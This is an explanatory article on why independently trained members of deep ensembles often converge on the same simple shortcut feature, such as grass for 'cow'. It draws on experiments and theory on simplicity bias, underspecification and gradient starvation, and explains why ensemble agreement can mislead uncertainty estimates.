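# Why independently trained neural ensembles converge on the same shortcut features

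## Ensembles, shortcuts and underspecification

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share an architecture and training dataset and differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Engineers average the networks' predictions to gain accuracy and use the differences between them to judge how far to trust them. The usual interpretation is that the networks disagree where the training data did not determine the answer. This interpretation depends on an assumption about which solutions separate training runs reach, and the evidence on this is mixed.

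### Training a network, and what the seed fixes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first. Training improves them by gradient descent. The program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the true labels. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. After many passes through the data, the loss is low. This procedure doesn't use the meaning of the labels, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

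*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) breaks the workflow around this loop into four steps. Developers split their labelled data at random into a training part and a held-out part. They choose an architecture, which determines what functions the network can represent. They minimize the average loss on the training part, then use the score on the held-out part to adjust the architecture and other settings by trial and error. Because the split is random, the held-out examples are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training examples. Data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution. A high held-out score is therefore evidence about how the network will do on in-distribution data, and about little else.

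The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, and many pipelines also crop or flip the training images at random. The seed fixes all of this, so Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, can treat a trained network as a deterministic function of the dataset and the seed. Changing the seed produces a network with different weights, but it is harder to say whether that network also computes a different function, one that gives some inputs a different label. For instance, renumbering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but leaves every prediction the same.

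### How to build an ensemble

Machine learning competitors had long used ensembles to squeeze out extra accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed them as a way to measure uncertainty. The leading alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting, and which was slow to train and awkward to implement. Their recipe is short. Draw M sets of random starting weights (they recommend M = 5). Train each network separately on the whole dataset, in its own shuffled order, with a loss that rewards honest probabilities; the standard classification loss qualifies. Then average the predicted probabilities with equal weight:

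$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of the m-th network, or member. The recipe also included optional extra training on slightly perturbed inputs, which doesn't matter for what follows.

Deep ensembles train every member on the whole dataset, whereas bagging, an older method, trains each model on a random resample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random initialization and shuffling produced enough variety without bagging, and that bagging made their results worse. Because the members of a deep ensemble share the same data, every difference between them comes from the random seed.

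Researchers use the term "deep ensemble" loosely, though. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, reviewed studies of uncertainty in medical image segmentation and found ten that claimed to use a deep ensemble. In seven, the members had trained on different subsets of the data. Such members may disagree simply because they saw different patients, so their disagreement is a poor guide to what one fixed dataset leaves undetermined.

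### Cows on grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can get a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The animal's shape is the intended feature, the one the designers want the network to use. The landscape is a shortcut feature (many papers say "spurious feature") because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on the training data and on in-distribution tests but fails out of distribution, where the intended rule keeps working. People decide which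 rule is intended. If the same photographs and labels were used for a task about landscapes, the animals would be the shortcut.

Real systems have shown something like this. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave three photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the water, the nearest it came was "mammal". Three pictures are an anecdote, but the main experiment points the same way. A classifier for wildlife cameras mislabelled 19% of animal images from locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations. (Light and vegetation change together from one site to the next, so the figures show dependence on surroundings in general, not on any one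 shortcut.)

A cow on sand is a conflict input because the intended feature indicates "cow" and the shortcut feature indicates "camel". Only conflict inputs can reveal which rule a network follows, since both rules give the same answer for a cow in a meadow. The held-out photographs contain as many meadows as the training photographs, so the usual accuracy check can't distinguish the rules. This requires a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not test. A simple one is to cut the cow out of its meadow and paste it onto a beach, leaving everything else unchanged. The change in the prediction measures the network's reliance on the background. If the probability for "cow" falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the network relies on grass a little, whereas a fall to 0.05 indicates almost total reliance.

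One reason to expect a network to rely on grass rather than the cow's shape is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. A meadow is a large patch of one colour, while the outline of a cow changes with every pose and viewing angle. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a boundary between the labels needs to classify as well as that feature allows, so the simplest features need only one.

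### What the data leave open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, supply the notation. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions an architecture can represent, and P the distribution behind the training data. The predictive risk of a function f is its expected loss on fresh examples from P:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

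The near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains the functions a training pipeline could return whose risk is about as low as any. D'Amour and colleagues leave "about" informal; with a small tolerance ε it becomes

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

They call a pipeline underspecified whenever this set holds many functions. This becomes a problem when those functions behave differently on other data, and this stricter sense of underspecification is what matters for images of cows on sand.

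A function counts as one the pipeline "could return", and so belongs to $\mathcal{F}^*$, because of its score. If the shape rule scores as well as the grass rule, it belongs to the set even if no seed leads training to it. Teney and colleagues build this into their definition, which measures underspecification by volume, as the share of all available functions that belong to the largest group whose members fit the training and held-out data well but give different predictions out of distribution. A handful of training runs produces only a few of the functions in that group, so D'Amour and colleagues call an ensemble of reruns a "conservative indicator" of what a pipeline leaves unspecified.

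Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels, every cow stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and every animal is in plain view. A rule based on landscape and a rule based on shape both score 100%, so both belong in $\mathcal{F}^*$. Neither these photographs nor more of the same kind would favour one rule over the other. If the pipeline returns the landscape rule and it then misclassifies a cow on a beach, that is an underspecified failure. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Agree to Disagree* that training data alone do not always reveal which features are spurious.

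If only 80% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the shape rule still scores 100% but the landscape rule falls to 80%, which puts it outside the near-optimal set. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that if grass goes with cows in only 80% of the pictures, the dataset already contains enough information to conclude that grass is not "cow". The paper also acknowledges that this standard is strict, because a few pictures labelled "cow" with no cow in them would disqualify the features of cows by the same logic. Even when a dataset favours shape, a network trained on it may not use shape.

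The other kind of failure occurs when some of the animals are hard to see. Suppose the animal is clearly visible in 90% of the photographs and a distant speck in the rest, and the landscape matches the animal 90% of the time in both groups. A network that used only shape would have to guess on the specks and would score 95%, while one that used landscape for the specks and shape for the rest would score 99%. Here the shortcut improves held-out accuracy, so the best-scoring function must use it, and it will label a distant cow on a beach as a camel. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, perhaps including things the image did not show, so training for accuracy favored using them. They would be missing in any clinic that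 ran the network before a doctor had examined the lesion.

If a shortcut raises accuracy, we expect well-trained ensemble members to share it, and their agreement reflects a fact about the data. If the data are neutral between grass and shape but all the members still rely on grass, the agreement must come from the architecture and the training procedure. We can't tell which case applies just from seeing five members all label a cow on a beach "camel".

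### Reading disagreement as ambiguity

The simplest measure of how far two networks differ is the one that Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, use: the share of inputs on which they predict different labels. Averaged over all pairs of M members and N inputs, this gives

$$D = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,f_i(x_n) \ne f_j(x_n)\,]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if members i and j give input $x_n$ different labels and 0 if they give it the same one. For a single photograph of a cow on sand, with three of five members predicting "cow" and two "camel", six of the ten pairs differ and D is 0.6, the most that five members and two labels allow. If all five say "camel", D is 0. The choice of inputs matters a good deal. In the dataset where every cow stands on grass, those same five members would agree on every held-out photograph, and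 D would be 0 there despite the split over the beach. (Other measures use the predicted probabilities as well as the labels, mutual information being the common one.)

Treating D as a sign of ambiguity is intuitive. Each member is a function that fits the data, so whether the members agree on an input seems to show whether the data determine the answer there. Fort and colleagues describe this in terms of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which function is right rather than noise in the labels. They argue that many settings of the weights may explain a finite dataset equally well, and that a good estimate has to capture that variety. The idea is in everyday use. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, writes of ensemble members that "their disagreement reflects genuine ambiguity in what the training data can determine". Kirscher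 and colleagues note that in medical imaging, such uncertainty estimates help to decide which scans go to a human expert. An expert may therefore never see a scan on which the members agree.

But the members are the functions that training happened to reach, and these need not be a fair sample of $\mathcal{F}^*$. The calculation also doesn't check whether the input resembles the training data, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out in a comparison of methods for engineering models. Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement tracks the training procedure and can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains.

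If every member learned to rely on grass, the ensemble would label the cow on sand "camel", with no disagreement and an average confidence as high as that of its members. Anyone who took D as a measure of ambiguity would conclude that the data determined the correct label, even though the data contained no cows on sand.

Researchers disagree about how often the members of real ensembles converge on the same shortcut. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) argue that networks trained with different starting weights and data orders still converge on very similar solutions, all shaped by the same simplicity bias. Fort and colleagues argue that different random starts produce functions with substantially different predictions, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that runs identical except for the seed can learn different shortcuts.

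## The case that every seed picks the simplest sufficient feature

Supporters of the convergence view note that a new seed leaves the data unchanged. If grass is easier to learn than the outline of a cow, it is easier for every member of the ensemble. So when one simple feature is enough to fit the labels, they expect every training run to end up using it, even if harder features would have worked just as well. This is hard to check on ordinary photographs, because nobody can list all the features that predict "cow", let alone rank them by simplicity. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by building datasets with features they designed themselves.

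### Features of known simplicity

Each example in the synthetic datasets is a list of numbers, and each number is one feature. The simplest kind of feature, called linear, lies between 0.1 and 1 for one label and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates the labels. In the harder kind, called a slab feature, the labels alternate along the number line. A 3-slab feature has one label in the middle and the other on both sides, so it takes two cuts. A 5-slab feature takes four cuts, and a 7-slab feature takes six. All of these features predict the label perfectly and differ only in simplicity, measured by the number of cuts they need.

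Their main dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features. A rule based on any one of these features scores 100%, so the near-optimal set contains at least 50 quite different functions. They use another dataset, with a single 5-slab feature among 7-slab features, to test whether networks favour linear features in particular or whichever feature is simplest in the data.

They also made an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. A 0 is always above a car, and a 1 is always above a truck. The digit corresponds to the linear feature, and the vehicle corresponds to the slabs.

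### Measuring reliance by shuffling

To find out which feature a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues break the link between one feature and the label while leaving the rest of the input alone. Take a test image of a 1 above a truck. Replace the digit with one from another test image picked at random, but keep the truck and the original label. About half the time the new digit will be a 0, which makes a conflict input. Then do the same for the whole test set and measure the accuracy again. For a set of features S, this randomized accuracy is

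$$\mathrm{Acc}_S(f) = \Pr\big[\,f(\tilde{x}_S,\; x_{\text{rest}}) = y\,\big]$$

where $x_{\text{rest}}$ and the label y come from one example and $\tilde{x}_S$ comes from another. A network that uses only the digit falls to 50%, since the new digit matches the label half the time. A network that uses only the vehicle scores the same as before.

Accuracy can miss a weak influence, though. Suppose the digit shifts a network's score up or down by 10 and the vehicle shifts it up or down by 1. The digit always decides the predicted label, so accuracy with shuffled digits is 50% even though the network makes some use of the vehicle. The test therefore also includes AUC, which measures how well the scores rank examples of one class above examples of the other (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Here the AUC would stay well above 0.5, because among images with the same digit the trucks would still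 outscore the cars. An AUC of 0.5 after shuffling one feature therefore means that the network makes essentially no use of the other features.

On both synthetic datasets, shuffling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, which is chance level, while shuffling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It also held when the dataset contained 249 complex features and one simple one. Shuffling the complex features also barely changed the raw scores behind the predicted probabilities, so the networks stayed about as confident. On MNIST-CIFAR, four common image architectures had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 with shuffled digits and 1.00 with shuffled vehicles, across three choices of digits and vehicles.

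These networks could have learned the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. An image network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%.

For deep ensembles, the most relevant checks varied the starting weights. Making these weights ten times larger or smaller had no effect, and neither did switching between two standard ways of drawing them. Shah and colleagues also trained a network to solve a dataset of 7-slab features, blended its weights with random ones in various proportions, and trained from each blend on data that also contained a linear feature. When the slab solution made up no more than half the blend, the trained network relied only on the linear feature. A network that started from the undiluted slab solution kept some of its reliance on slabs but also learned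 the linear feature. The starting point can therefore matter, but an ordinary seed is very unlikely to put a network near a slab solution, so this exception does little to weaken the convergence view.

These results also have some theoretical support. Shah and colleagues prove a version of them for networks with one hidden layer, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training favors a simple shortcut in another small model when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

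### When the simple feature is less accurate

So far the simple feature was as accurate as its rivals, so the networks' choice could have been a harmless way to break a tie. To test whether networks would still choose the simple feature when it was less accurate, Shah and colleagues set the linear feature to a random value near zero in a tenth of the examples, where it carried no information about the label. A rule that uses only this feature has to guess on those examples and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is at most 95%. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, each of which still predicted the label perfectly.

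The networks relied on the 95% feature. Shah and colleagues tried six sizes of fully connected network. For each size, they searched 180 combinations of training settings and chose those that did best on held-out data. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to 50% when they shuffled the noisy feature, so the networks were not using the slabs. Networks trained on the slabs alone scored about 100%. Training accuracy was 98% or higher, above what the noisy feature allows, so the networks had memorized many of the uninformative examples instead of learning a slab.

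This matters for how to read agreement. The data in this experiment are not ambiguous, since held-out accuracy clearly favours the slabs. With any tolerance much below five percentage points, the functions that training returned aren't even in the near-optimal set. An ensemble of such networks could agree on every conflict input and be wrong on all of them, and the reason would lie entirely in the training procedure and the architecture. (Shah and colleagues are careful to add that a failed search over settings doesn't prove that no version of gradient descent could do better.)

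### What happens when such networks form an ensemble

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two datasets. The first had perfectly predictive 7-slab features and a linear feature that was uninformative in half of the examples, which capped that feature's accuracy at 75%. The second had only 5-slab features, all equally simple and perfectly predictive. The researchers kept the training sets small enough that single networks overfitted and scored about 75% on either dataset. Then they combined independently trained networks into ensembles of three, five and ten.

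On the dataset with equally simple features, ensembles of five improved accuracy by about 15% and ensembles of ten by about 20%. Their members had relied on different slabs because of their random starting weights, so averaging them pooled several features and cancelled some of the overfitting. On the dataset with the noisy linear feature, accuracy stayed at 75% for every ensemble size. All the members had relied on the linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so averaging couldn't correct the errors.

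The first of these datasets narrows the convergence claim, because it shows that different seeds do lead to different features when several tie for simplest. Real photographs may well contain such ties. One member might rely on the green of the grass and another on the blue of the sky, and the two could then disagree about a cow on a beach without either of them using the cow. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the gains from ensembles in practice may come from pooling several simple, noisy features such as colour and texture, and not from learning complex ones such as shape. If that is right, disagreement between members wouldn't show that any of them had found the intended feature.

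### Thirty-two seeds and four features

The tables in that work mostly give averages over runs, and an average near chance could hide an occasional exception. Teney and colleagues looked for such exceptions by extending MNIST-CIFAR to collages of four blocks: an MNIST digit, a photographed house number from SVHN, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the 51,200 training collages, each block on its own determines the label. In each of the four test sets, only one block still matches the label, while the other three vary at random. A network scores above chance on a test set only if it uses that set's informative block.

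The researchers trained 32 networks that differed only in their seeds and recorded the best score among them on each test set. They repeated the procedure five times. To see what was learnable, they also trained the same architecture on collages in which only one block carried information.

| Block | Accuracy when only this block is informative in training | Best of 32 seeds when all four are informative |
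|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SVHN house number | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 vehicle | 68.7% | 50.1% |

This is the most direct evidence for the convergence view, because it reports the best score among an ensemble's individual members. A single network that made real use of the clothing would have raised the third score well above 50%, and none of the 160 networks did. The 51.2% isn't much of an exception. Networks trained on collages where only the digit was informative scored 50.5% on the same test set, so at most a few members picked up a trace of the clothing. Dropout, a common technique that randomly blanks out part of the input during training, raised the best scores on the three neglected blocks only to between 53% and 55%.

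However, the experiment used tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and shrunken greyscale images. For networks like these, a rule based on the vehicle reaches 69% accuracy on held-out collages, while a rule based on the digit reaches 99.7%. This makes it hard to tell whether every seed picks the simplest feature or the feature that works best for this architecture. The slab datasets don't have this problem, because their complex features were at least as accurate as the simple one. When Teney and colleagues added a penalty for members that used the input in similar ways, some members did learn each of the neglected blocks, so training could reach those solutions.

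Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tested larger networks in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. They trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18s, a standard image architecture, on three datasets in which several features predicted the label equally well. The first contained drawn shapes that varied in colour, orientation, size and outline. The second contained photographs of faces in which age, ethnicity and gender all matched the label. The third also contained faces, with pale skin and an oval face as the features. When the networks were not explicitly trained to differ, all 100 relied on colour in the first dataset, ethnicity in the second and pale skin in the third.

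The experiment on photographs shows that seeds agree on the leading feature, but not whether they rely on it to the same degree. Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to whichever feature gave it the highest accuracy on a test set where only that feature matched the label. By this rule, a network that relied mostly on ethnicity and partly on gender counts the same as one that relied on ethnicity alone.

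### How far this carries beyond designed data

The obvious objection is that the researchers built the datasets to contain a simple feature that predicts the label perfectly or nearly so, whereas most real data are messier. Even for the face datasets, Scimeca and colleagues kept only the photographs whose features lined up with the label.

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same problems occur across other datasets and domains, and they hypothesize that real-world spurious features are simple. Teney and colleagues claim more strongly that changing the seed, architecture or training settings has no effect on simplicity bias. They cite their own collages and the work of Shah and colleagues, which is thin support for such a general claim. They also have some data on ordinary photographs. They trained 64 classifiers to recognize activities such as climbing, using training pictures that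 showed rock and test pictures that showed ice. The classifiers averaged 62.0% on the test pictures and the best reached only 64.9%, so no seed produced a much better solution. But all 64 were small networks on top of one shared, frozen image network, which left them less room to differ than the members of a normal deep ensemble would have.

The definition of simplicity doesn't transfer easily to photographs. Nobody has counted the cuts needed to separate photographs of meadows from photographs of deserts. If researchers call a feature simple because networks tend to learn it, the claim that networks learn the simplest feature is true by definition and predicts nothing. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) defines a network as biased toward simplicity if its output depends on only a few directions in the space of possible inputs, which can be checked on real data. The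 paper proves that this happens for a class of datasets and confirms it in experiments on real ones. These results show that each network uses only a small part of the input, but not that different seeds use the same part.

The strength of the shortcut also seems to matter. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ordinary networks on several datasets designed to contain a perfect shortcut, then tested them on images where the shortcut was random. Accuracy was 12.3% on coloured digits, where chance is 10%, and 50.0% on a version of MNIST-CIFAR. Ordinary training reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background only partly predicts the kind of bird. The datasets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but networks that relied on the background alone would probably have scored lower on Waterbirds.

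Other work also suggests that an imperfect shortcut leaves more room for the intended feature. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), the digit in MNIST-CIFAR matched the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. Networks trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, then made better use of the vehicle than networks trained with the plain version. Shah and colleagues had found no difference between the two methods on slab data with a perfect simple feature. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that the amount of data matters too. In their theory, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once the complex feature's extra accuracy, added up over all the training examples, outweighs its extra complexity. Networks in their partly synthetic benchmark followed this pattern. On this account, the simplest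 sufficient feature depends on the amount of data as well as the task, so a feature that suffices for a thousand examples may not suffice for a million. But in the noisy slab experiment, 40,000 examples weren't enough to move the networks off a feature that was wrong 5% of the time, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this account.

Some evidence from larger image tasks also counts against full convergence. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared the internal features of an ensemble of independently trained networks with those of a single network that had more parameters. Simple classifiers built on the ensemble's features did much better out of distribution. If the members had all learned the same features, combining them should have added little.

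Ensemble members that share a shortcut can still disagree on inputs where the shortcut is absent. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, and coloured the training images to match the group. They then tested the ensembles on uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the groups. When the colour matched the group in at least 95% of the training images, the members gave confident and conflicting answers on most of the zeros. All three members had probably learned to use colour, which doesn't determine a label for an uncoloured digit, so the seed probably decided each member's answer. The convergence view predicts agreement when the shortcut is present and misleading, as with a cow on sand, but it doesn't predict agreement when the shortcut is absent, as with a cow in front of a blank wall.

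## How training leads different starting points to the same feature

A new seed gives every hidden unit different starting weights, yet in most of the experiments above it did not change which feature the trained network relied on. Theoretical work on small networks explains why. Early in training, gradient descent increases the weights on one feature much faster than the weights on the others, almost regardless of where they start. Once that feature fits the training examples, the remaining loss is too small to make the network learn much about the other features.

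### A theorem about one linear feature and one slab

Shah and colleagues proved the first part for a simplified version of their slab data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input number is a linear feature that equals y. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 when y is −1 and randomly +1 or −1 when y is +1. The remaining d − 2 numbers are noise. Either feature alone is enough to classify every example.

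The network has one hidden layer of k units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \,\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)$$

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not (engineers call this a ReLU). Each output weight $v_j$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ at random and stays fixed. Gradient descent changes only the weights $w_{ij}$, which start as small random numbers. According to the theorem, after a small number of steps the network classifies almost all new examples correctly, and its hidden units have

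$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

where O means "at most a constant multiple of". The weight on the linear feature is larger by a factor of at least roughly √d, and the weight on the slab has barely left its initial size.

The difference comes from how the examples' effects on the weights add up. Each example on which a unit is active pushes the unit's weight on input $i$ by an amount proportional to $v_j\,y\,x_i$. For the linear feature, $y\,x_1$ is always 1, so every example pushes the weight in the same direction. A unit is active on about half the examples, so after t steps of size η its weight is about $t\eta v_j/2$, which reaches $2v_j$ after 4/η steps. For the slab, examples labelled −1 give no push, because $x_2$ is 0, and examples labelled +1 push up as often as down. These pushes cancel except for a remainder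 proportional to the slab weight, which is tiny. Over the whole run, the proof's upper limit on that weight grows by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

Putting $w_{1j} \approx 2v_j$ into the formula for the network gives $f(x) \approx x_1$. The seed determines which units have positive output weights, so different seeds give different weights, but the networks compute nearly the same function.

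The theorem holds "with high probability" over both the random starting weights and the random draw of training data, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. Nearly all starting weights therefore lead to the linear feature, so the members of an ensemble should converge on it rather than split between the two features. If a single run fails with probability δ, the probability that at least one of five members fails is at most 5δ, even though they share a dataset.

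The proof follows training only while every example still contributes to the loss, so it leaves open whether the slab could catch up later.

### How the leading feature starves the others

The standard classification loss makes catching up difficult. For labels of +1 and −1, the loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, and the example's contribution to the gradient carries the factor

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}}$$

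which is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. At the start of training, scores are near 0 and α is about 0.5 for every photograph. Suppose the network then learns to use grass and gives each cow in a meadow a score of 5. For those photographs α is now 0.0067, so they teach the network about the cow's outline 75 times more slowly than at the start. Photographs that the network gets wrong, such as cows on sand, keep a large α, but the training set may contain few of them or none.

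*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where a feature present in every example of a class slowed the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to the second. The first feature starves the second if

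$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening the first feature lowers the network's response to the second, although the second has not changed. The paper proves that this happens when the first feature is stronger and the two overlap in the training examples. The proof covers two classes, two features and networks so wide that their outputs are almost linear in their weights.

The same paper shows that a small change in the data can trigger the effect. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved clusters of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow straight gap between the clusters, the network learned a boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor standard remedies such as dropout restored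 the curved boundary.

Better evidence that starvation causes the neglect comes from experiments that reduce starvation. The researchers added a penalty on large scores, which keeps α from falling close to zero. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network that used only the digit could reach at most 75%. On photographs of celebrities, ordinary networks got the hair colour right for 40% of blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training data. A variant of the penalty raised this to 83%. These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers tuned the digit experiment on test data. Colour was also more accurate than shape during training in that experiment, so some reliance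 on it was reasonable. Still, the results show that the networks could learn the neglected features and that a change aimed at starvation was enough to make them do so.

Gradient starvation leads ensemble members to the same feature only if that feature gets ahead in nearly every run. It holds back whichever feature is behind, so if the seed determined which one got ahead, starvation would keep ensemble members relying on different features.

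### A shortcut against a rule with two inputs

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* follows both effects through a whole training run. Each input has d numbers, each either +1 or −1. Under the intended rule, exclusive-or (XOR), the label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, so neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network again has one hidden layer, but gradient descent now trains both layers, using the standard loss.

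Training goes through three phases. At first, some hidden units have a shortcut weight with the wrong sign for their output weight. The first phase is very short and corrects all of these signs, which removes one of the differences between seeds. In the second phase, the shortcut and XOR weights both grow in proportion to their size and at comparable rates, but each step also gives the shortcut an additional push. The corresponding push for XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d, because a unit gets hardly any consistent signal about XOR until it has suitable weights on both numbers. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the shortcut. In the third phase, which takes up most of the run, scores on the examples that the shortcut fits are large, so α is small and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

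The theorem shows that, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, the trained network correctly classifies at least a fraction $1 - d^{-C}$ of the inputs where the shortcut matches the label, and at most a fraction $d^{-C}$ of the conflict inputs. Training lasts about as long as a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. An ensemble of these networks would mislabel almost every conflict input with almost no disagreement, even though the XOR rule fits the training data perfectly and the shortcut does not.

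The proof requires conflict inputs to be very rare in training, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. When their share is larger, the outcome can change, because the network keeps getting these examples wrong and their α stays high. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, some units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut. The paper also derives a formula for the time XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in a simplified model with one hidden unit. With a starting XOR weight of 0.001, cutting the share of conflict inputs from 10% to 1% makes this time four to five times longer. Making the starting weight ten times smaller lengthens it by only about 30%. In this model, the share of conflict inputs matters much more than the seed, although two seeds could still differ in which feature is stronger if training stopped around the time XOR overtakes the shortcut.

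### A race between two features

The following calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how large a difference between seeds would have to be to change the outcome. When gradient descent trains both layers, the gradient for a weight in one layer is proportional to a weight in the other, so small weights grow roughly exponentially. Suppose the weight on feature i is

$$w_i(t) = \varepsilon_i\, e^{a_i t}$$

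where $\varepsilon_i$ is the initial weight, which the seed determines, and $a_i$ is the strength of the feature, which depends on the data. Strength combines how large the feature's values are and how reliably they predict the label. The first weight to reach 1 wins, because the other feature then starves. Feature i gets there at time

$$t_i = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon_i)}{a_i}$$

If the stronger feature has an initial weight of 0.001 and a strength of 1, it arrives at time 6.9. A feature half as strong with the same initial weight arrives at time 13.8. To arrive first, it would need an initial weight above 0.032, about 32 times that of the stronger feature. A feature 95% as strong would need only about 1.4 times the stronger feature's initial weight.

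To turn this into a statement about seeds, suppose that each seed draws both initial weights from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.001:

| Strength of the weaker feature, relative to the stronger | Initial weight it needs, as a multiple of 0.001 | Share of seeds in which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 11% |
| 95% | 1.4 | 38% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Real networks have many hidden units, so chance matters less. If 100 units each have random starting weights, and the race depends on the root-mean-square size of the weights on each feature, that size varies by only about 7% from seed to seed. The weaker feature, with 95% of the stronger one's strength, would then win in fewer than one seed in a thousand. The seed matters only when the two features are almost equally strong, which fits the finding that networks picked different slabs when all the slabs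 were equally simple.

The exponential formula is crude, but it agrees with an established result about networks without ReLUs. As Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain, gradient descent from small initial weights learns the components of such a network one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and each takes a time proportional to 1 divided by its strength. (The optimizer Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the race doesn't apply to it.)

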